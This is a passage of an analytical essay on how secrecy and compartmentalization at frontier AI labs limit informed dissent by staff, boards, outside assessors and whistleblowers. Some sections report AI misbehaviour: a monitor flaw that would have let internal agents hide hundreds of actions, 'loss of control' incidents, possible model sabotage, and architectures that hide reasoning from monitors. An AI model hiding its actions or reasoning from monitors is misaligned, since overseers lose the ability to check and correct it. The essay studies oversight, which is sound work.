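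Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, worried as much about honest mistakes as about seizures of power. In his AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether such a system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would then decide which of the checkers' concerns to take seriously. For instance, the executives and officials might have to decide whether to approve a redesign that would make the model's thoughts easier to monitor but the model less powerful.

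Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a dangerous system that this group believes is safe. He gives rough percentages for the possible outcomes, but they add up to 95% and include categories he doesn't define, so his reasoning deserves more weight than his numbers. He once opposed openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard anyway, and that the Chinese government would probably learn what was happening even if the American public did not.

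| Work | What it said about the present | What it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it | Companies will keep more of their best models internal, some of them permanently |
| Forethought | Many employees could use their company's best models, including versions with few safety limits | Only a few executives or officials may have full access |
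| AI Futures Project | Companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after reaching it (a guess) | For some months, only a few siloed teams, leaders and security staff will know what the first AGI can do |

All three works rely more on reasoning about incentives than on observed cases of leaders keeping models for themselves. Stix and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that there is little public information about how companies use their models internally.

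The evidence from later events is mixed. OpenAI restricted internal use of its model for long tasks in 2026, which fits Forethought's prediction that access will narrow as models become more dangerous. But Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos and disclosed a large jump in its hacking ability before releasing it, as Charnock and colleagues note. Kokotajlo expected leaders to hide that kind of progress, although his prediction was about AGI. Neither case shows executives keeping a model from the rest of the company.

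Competition might also prevent any one group from getting far ahead. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubted that AI could improve itself rapidly in secret, because such a system would be extremely valuable on the market and many companies would be trying to build one. The forum post *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* predicts that rivals will match Mythos before long, but adds that wide access to powerful hacking tools would let smaller groups cause serious political disruption. Competition is also less reassuring if AI research speeds up, because a lead of a few months would then be a much bigger advantage.

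### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about whether labs will keep their best models to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 10 expected labs to keep them internal, 4 expected a public release, and 6 gave mixed answers. The abstract also reports that 17 of the 25 expected, more broadly, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for their own use.

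In 12 interviews, researchers argued that releasing such a model would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a lab might use more profitably for its own research than for serving customers. The opposite pressure, to release models in order to earn revenue and satisfy investors, also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that holding a model back is expensive for companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year.

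These answers provide little information about siloing, because the participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public. A model that all of a lab's employees can use is internal in that sense. The abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews, while the concern that automated research would make other AI risks worse came up in 18.

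The interviews also provide some evidence of open discussion. Researchers at frontier labs reported regular conversations about AI that improves itself, and two said their leaders encouraged these conversations. But siloing restricts this kind of general discussion least. The sample was also small and not random. The interviewers invited 182 people, and only seven of the 25 who agreed were working at frontier labs. The interviewers used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories, which adds some uncertainty to the counts.

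### The power leaders already had

Founders and chief executives controlled strategy at these companies before the restrictions. Google's leaders signed their Pentagon agreement despite open opposition from staff, so they did not need secrecy to do it. Without siloing, the same people would still choose partners, budgets and release dates.

Siloing mainly affects people's ability to judge a decision well, rather than their authority to make it, so this is a good reply only to those who blame siloing for the whole imbalance. Even if staff can't overrule leaders, those who know the facts can show leaders what they have misunderstood. OpenAI kept its own Pentagon deal but changed the wording within days of criticism. That criticism would have been easier to dismiss if it had come only from people who didn't know what the deal concerned.

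To measure the effect, a researcher would need the lab's cooperation to compare similar decisions, some made openly and some within a siloed group, and to find out what objections the excluded staff would have raised. Without such a comparison, the claim that siloing makes leaders' decisions worse is an inference from experiments on hidden profiles and from cases such as the Bay of Pigs.

A second reply is that somebody has to understand the strategy as a whole. A company with thousands of employees can't have everyone read everything, and a strategy that no one person understood would probably be worse than one that ten people did. This justifies letting some people see across compartments, but it doesn't justify making all of them executives or exempting executives from restrictions. Forethought recommends splitting the development of a model among separate teams so that no individual,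 however senior, can secretly alter it, and compartments of this kind would limit leaders' power.

### Would theft be worse?

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known argument that loose security is the greater danger. His 2024 essay collection, Situational Awareness, claimed that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no vetting or siloing. He estimated that only dozens of people at a given lab needed to know how to implement any one breakthrough. He wanted labs to vet and silo those people and monitor them intensively.

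He worried most that China would steal an AI system capable of doing AI research just as the system began to improve itself. An American lead of one or two years might then shrink to a month or two. He thought a long lead would give the leading lab time to make its systems safe, and that losing it would force the lab to rush. On this view, two governments racing with the same technology are a bigger problem than a few unaccountable executives in San Francisco.

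The argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves and how decisive it proves in a conflict. Kannegieter (2024) thought Aschenbrenner's claims about imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a national-security contest makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found his dated forecasts more convincing for computing and energy than for politics. According to Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund based on the essay's thesis, which gives him a financial interest in his forecasts about AI, though not an obvious one in siloing.

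Even if Aschenbrenner's forecasts are right, they justify less secrecy than they might seem to. He accepted that more people might need to know the general idea behind a breakthrough. A spy gains much more from the details of a training method than from learning that a model failed a safety test, so the risk of theft is a better reason to hide the method than to hide the failure.

Aschenbrenner's essay also cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal an AGI's weights if it made that its top priority, even if a private lab did everything it could to protect them. If so, a lab acting alone would get limited protection from the attacker Aschenbrenner feared most, and its internal debate would still suffer. It could still be much better protected against weaker thieves. Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets could be protected too, pointing to trading firms that keep their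 methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation.

### What a board can find out

Perhaps ordinary employees don't need to know everything if directors do. A board can question executives, commission an investigation and dismiss the chief executive. Delaware law, under which OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, also lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. On paper, a director with such a purpose should be able to see into any compartment.

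Directors have to know what information to ask for. OpenAI's outside directors could have demanded the plans for ChatGPT, but they didn't know a launch was coming. Like any employee, they would learn little from a code name in a budget. Executives normally prepare the papers for board meetings and suggest what to discuss, so the people whose judgment the board is supposed to check decide most of what it reads. Outside directors may also need an expert to explain a test result, and the available experts may all work for the chief executive.

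OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 shows how much a board can depend on one insider. Three of the six directors, including Altman and Ilya Sutskever, also worked for the company. The other three had a majority only because Sutskever joined them, and they also relied on evidence he had gathered. They might have learned much less if he had been loyal to Altman, or if compartmentalization had kept him from knowing much about the rest of the company.

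Employees can sometimes tell directors what executives leave out. Some OpenAI staff took security concerns to the board before ChatGPT launched, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal on model design with a director. OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking, but according to thezvi, he says the company explicitly told him it would not have fired him if not for the security memo he had shared with the board. If his account is true, employees might reasonably hesitate to go to directors.

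Safety committees have much the same problem, since they can't review a model that nobody sends them. Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her a model could skip OpenAI's internal safety board, which shows how a committee might be bypassed. Regulators also rely on what the company tells them. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

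A board can reduce the concentration of judgment if its members have independent technical advice and can speak to staff without an executive present. If members hear only from executives, they add authority to decisions without adding much information. It is not publicly known which case better describes the boards of the main labs today.

### When leaders don't know either

Executives who are entitled to know every secret will not know them all. If the ten executives in the imaginary lab divided the 4,950 pairs of secrets equally, each would have 495 to consider. At an hour per pair, that would take about 12 weeks of full-time work, and the secrets would have changed by the end. The executives would have to rely on summaries, as Dr. Chen did.

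Bad news can get lost in summaries on its way up. Suppose a tester finds a flaw, and the news must pass through three people to reach the chief executive. If each has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of passing it on accurately, it gets there about 51% of the time. With three independent routes of the same length, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. Real routes are seldom fully independent, but having fewer of them usually makes it harder for bad news to arrive. An open lab is more likely to have extra routes, because an engineer on another team might notice the flaw and mention it to a different manager. In a strict compartment, the news has to go through one head, who may also be the person most embarrassed by the flaw.

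People inside a compartment may also withhold information from their own superiors, as Groves was willing to do with Stimson. A project leader at a lab could use the need-to-know rule to avoid awkward questions from another executive. Siloing would then concentrate judgment in the project leader, who may know little about the company's wider plans.

Greater reliance on AI could make this worse. Stix and colleagues briefly raise the possibility that an internal model could give a company's leaders misleading strategic advice. If the model had also replaced most of the researchers, few people would be left who knew enough about the work to notice and tell the leaders.

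## Can a lab protect its secrets and keep informed argument?

A lab can probably protect its secrets and keep informed argument for most decisions. An objection usually depends on what a model can do, what could go wrong and when someone will decide, and a lab can share all of this without explaining how it trained the model. But no single arrangement gives the whole staff all three conditions for informed dissent. Several arrangements that labs adopted in 2026 are too narrow or too slow to help an employee who has two weeks to object.

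### Results without the recipe

Under an ordinary need-to-know rule, staff learn only what their tasks require. A lab could instead tell them what they need to judge a decision: the model's test results, its known failures, when the decision will be made and who will make it. The training recipe would stay compartmentalized.

In 2022, Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, published an early written policy that could support this. It covers "infohazards", which the company defines as information that could speed up the arrival of AGI if it spread. Conjecture justified the policy with the same arithmetic as the leak formula. Every secret project therefore has a document naming the people who know about it. The document also lists any facts that the members have agreed to share with a wider group, which Conjecture calls whitelisted information. A lab could whitelist a model's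 test results and keep the method secret.

Conjecture also limited the acceptable reasons for secrecy. Its policy covers information about making AI more capable and explicitly excludes "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards". A manager could not use it to hide an unpopular contract or a merely embarrassing test result.

In other ways, the policy gives colleagues little information to debate. Employees may reveal that they are working on a secret project but nothing more, and ideally nobody without a need to know would learn how many such projects exist. Whitelisting also requires the agreement of those who know the secret, so a member embarrassed by a failed test might block it. A lab would do better to share safety results by default and require the project's leader to justify withholding them.

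Sharing results can weaken security. Conjecture thought it would be dangerous even to let outsiders know it was interested in a published technique for training models faster, because this would draw attention to the idea. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a model's family could reveal a new training run well before release. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. A lab could do the same internally by telling safety staff at once and everyone else a few days later, as long as the delay ended before the decision.

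Anthropic comes closest to this design, if Amodei is right that it keeps its methods secret but talks openly about strategy. Under such a design, staff can get the facts and notice of a decision, but those in charge may still not listen.

### A challenger in every compartment

A lab could also give access to someone whose job is to look for reasons to stop the project. This challenger would attend the project's meetings, see its methods as well as its results, and send a written opinion to the people making the decision. The challenger would meet all three conditions. Everyone else would have to trust a person whose evidence they couldn't see, as the Chicago scientists had to trust the four on the scientific panel.

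Adding a challenger increases the risk of a leak only slightly. In the imaginary lab with 100 secrets, each known to 20 people with a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, a 21st person raises the risk for one secret from 9.5% to 10%. The lab could appoint 100 challengers, one per secret, or a single challenger who reads everything. Either choice adds an average of half a leaked secret per year, but with a single challenger, leaks would be rarer and could expose all 100 secrets at once. On the other hand, a single challenger could notice that two harmless-looking projects were dangerous together. A few challengers, each covering a group of related projects, seem a reasonable compromise.

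Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, knew every secret as its "infohazard coordinator". The stated reason was that whoever runs the company needs an overview of what it is working on. This makes sense for strategy but provides no independent check. Leahy also had the final word when members disagreed about letting someone in on a secret, and he decided whether a leak was intentional. If he was the suspect, the next person in a named line of succession would judge the case, possibly with outside help.

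A project's leader should not be able to appoint its challenger or keep that person out of meetings. Google's privacy reviewers on Dragonfly reportedly had no protection against being kept out.

### Expiry dates and appeals

Under Conjecture's policy, making a project secret is easier than loosening its restrictions later. Anyone may ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Every member of a secret project and the coordinator must agree to loosen its restrictions. The company planned to discuss the policy and update its access lists each quarter, but a restriction would continue until somebody ended it.

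With an expiry date, a restriction would end unless somebody gave a reason to renew it. The US government has long used such dates. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, required officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classified information. A lab could choose much shorter periods, since some methods give it an advantage for only weeks. The main security risk is that somebody forgets to renew a restriction on a method that is still valuable.

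Secrecy restrictions usually expire too late to affect the original decision, but their expiry gives staff facts they can use in debating the next one. A project leader who knows that colleagues will read the file in six months may also be more careful.

Appeals could work faster, since a small panel from outside the project could hear from an employee whom the project's leader had refused access, and rule within days. The 2009 order encouraged people to challenge classifications they thought improper, forbade retribution and let them appeal to a panel from several agencies. But it offered this only to people already authorized to hold the information. Conjecture's policy has a similar limit, because a member of a secret project has to propose each new member.

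Employees can't appeal against exclusion from a project they have never heard of. A lab that allowed appeals would need a register of compartments, with a short description of each one's risks and a person to contact. A spy would find the register useful, so the lab might show the full version only to the panel, which could alert employees whose work was relevant. The security team would also have to agree not to treat a good-faith appeal as a sign of spying. Frontier labs have said little publicly about how employees could appeal when they are refused access.

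### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company decides which models its staff may use. It says a model starts in isolated research environments, then moves to internal deployment and finally to release, and needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

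OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, describes the advisory group as leaders from different parts of the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board committee oversees the process. If a model reaches the highest danger threshold, Critical, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. After the Hugging Face attack, the company announced that it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

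Members of the advisory group can meet all three conditions for informed dissent if the decision reaches them. The word "may" leaves room for someone to decide that a model doesn't need the group's attention. Murati's testimony about OpenAI's internal safety board shows why that discretion matters.

The board committee is better placed than an ordinary director to learn about unreleased models. In its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. The committee and the full board can delay a release over security concerns, according to The Decoder. It is less clear whether they can delay wider use inside the company.

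In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added the researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to this committee. He had evaluated frontier models for the US government, so he should need less help from executives to interpret a test result. Conjecture had considered him as one of the outsiders it might consult before making private information public. Giving a few directors more information adds little security risk, but it helps staff only if they can reach those directors.

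### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

External assessors can check a lab's claims for people who aren't allowed to see the evidence. They can also give employees someone to talk to outside the chain of command. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that assessors often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so each lab and assessor has to negotiate what it means.

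Anthropic's agreement with METR is the more generous of the two labs' arrangements. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover. Other assessors get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where assessors investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

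Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company, and METR (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions were sound. A lab could adapt this for its own staff by letting a safety researcher who had read a restricted file tell excluded colleagues whether the summary they received was fair.

In an OpenAI pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the premises. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.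 OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The assessors could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell how much is missing. Other work had been clearer about redactions. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) makes the same statement about OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack.

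In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six-person team will work inside the company for four months, but may talk freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack. thezvi quotes another term, which bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

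These rules have a legitimate purpose, since an employee's remark may be wrong or reveal a valuable method. But they make assessors much less useful to a dissenter. An employee who isn't on the list can't tell Apollo about a worrying test without OpenAI learning of the conversation, and the October dismissals give staff a reason to avoid that. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would do more to meet the third condition.

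Access is also of limited use without enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. The investigators considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Every assessor is one more person who could leak, and labs worry that assessors will take secrets to rivals. Attackers have also targeted METR, which disclosed that they had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems (METR, 2026). METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Having assessors work on devices that stay on the lab's premises reduces this risk without limiting what they can read.

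### What a whistleblower may reveal

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money that staff had earned.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
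- Staff could also raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The principles mainly address whether an employee can reach someone who will act. Some laws now do this too.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
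| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Security lapses, legal violations, and failure to address a substantial and specific danger | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

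SB 53 lets these employees go to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The attorney general appears willing to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents of "loss of control". But a data engineer who saw an alarming test result would probably fall outside SB 53's definition. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected breach of law, but a test result can be dangerous without suggesting that anyone broke the law.

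The EU directive also protects whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. This could help an employee in Europe who opened a file meant for another team.

These rights help little if the employee never learns the fact. To use invented numbers, suppose three testers know that a model failed a test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is about 14%. A law that doubled each tester's chance of reporting it would raise this to 27%. If all 20 people in the compartment knew, each with the original 5% chance, the figure would be 64%. A lab could therefore undo much of the benefit of a whistleblower law by narrowing access, without punishing anyone.

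Mandatory reports rely less on an individual's courage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards.

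Delaney and colleagues want labs to produce a new report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why the deployment is safe. Details that could help a malicious insider would go to regulators in a confidential annex. Charnock and colleagues would also have labs disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior they are, which would help show whether a few leaders are keeping the best models for themselves. They add that such disclosures can reassure a lab's own board and safety teams as well as outsiders.

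### Two weeks to object

Suppose FrontierOrg has 2,000 staff, 50 of whom may use an unreleased model. On day 0, three testers find that it can break into well-defended networks, which crosses the company's danger threshold. On day 14, executives will decide whether to give the model to every researcher. Models deployed internally at OpenAI can reach the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IThome's summary of OpenAI's November post. If FrontierOrg's model had similar access, a mistake could do harm before any customer used it.

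| Design | Who learns of the result | When | What they can do by day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know only | Testers, the project head and executives | Days 0–2 | Testers can object to the project head |
| Results shared, method restricted | All staff | Day 3 | Question the result and the plan |
| Named challenger | One person | Day 0 | Study everything and write to the executives |
| Appeal to a panel | An engineer who saw the notice gets the full test logs | Day 10 | Check the logs and object |
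| 90-day expiry | All staff | Day 90 | Nothing |
| Advisory group and board committee | A few leaders and directors | Before day 14, if someone refers the case | Recommend safeguards or press for a delay |
| External assessor | The assessor's team | Day 0, if the model is within its scope | Warn the company privately |
| Quarterly report | The regulator | Up to three months later | Probably nothing |
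| Whistleblower law | The attorney general, if a tester reports it | Any time from day 0 | Ask questions |

The dates are illustrative, but the designs work better together. The challenger can start before the notice goes out, and the engineer needs the notice to appeal.

The notice is also the riskiest part. If each of the 2,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, there is about a 26% chance that someone will reveal the result between day 3 and day 14. If the notice goes to 200 people from different teams instead, the chance is about 3%. Those 200 would include many people the project head didn't choose. Rivals and thieves would learn from a leak that the model was worth stealing, but not how to build one.

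Legal deadlines are too slow for this case. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Crossing a capability threshold in a test probably doesn't count as an incident, and even if it did, the ordinary deadline wouldn't fall until day 15. Under the EU directive, a company may take up to three months to tell a whistleblower what it has done about their report.

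### When the method is the danger

Now suppose the testers' concern is that the model's new architecture hides much of its reasoning. FrontierOrg could still tell its staff how often the monitors missed bad behavior. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, so a lab could share such figures for each model. But staff would need to understand the design to judge whether the company should use more of it in the next model.

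Labs are least willing to share this information. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic's ban on sharing architectures limits METR's conclusions. METR can point this out, but it can't supply the missing analysis.

A lab could still share the secret with a few more people: a challenger, a technically qualified director and perhaps two external assessors. They could study the design in a secure room and answer a question agreed in advance, such as whether people could still monitor the next model by reading its chain of thought. Each person would add only a small risk of a leak, and the lab could publish their answer without revealing the design.

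The choice of these people would matter a lot, because almost nobody else could check their reasoning. Letting the design's critics choose one of them would help. If the group disagreed, the lab would have to share the design more widely or let its executives settle a question that most staff couldn't examine.
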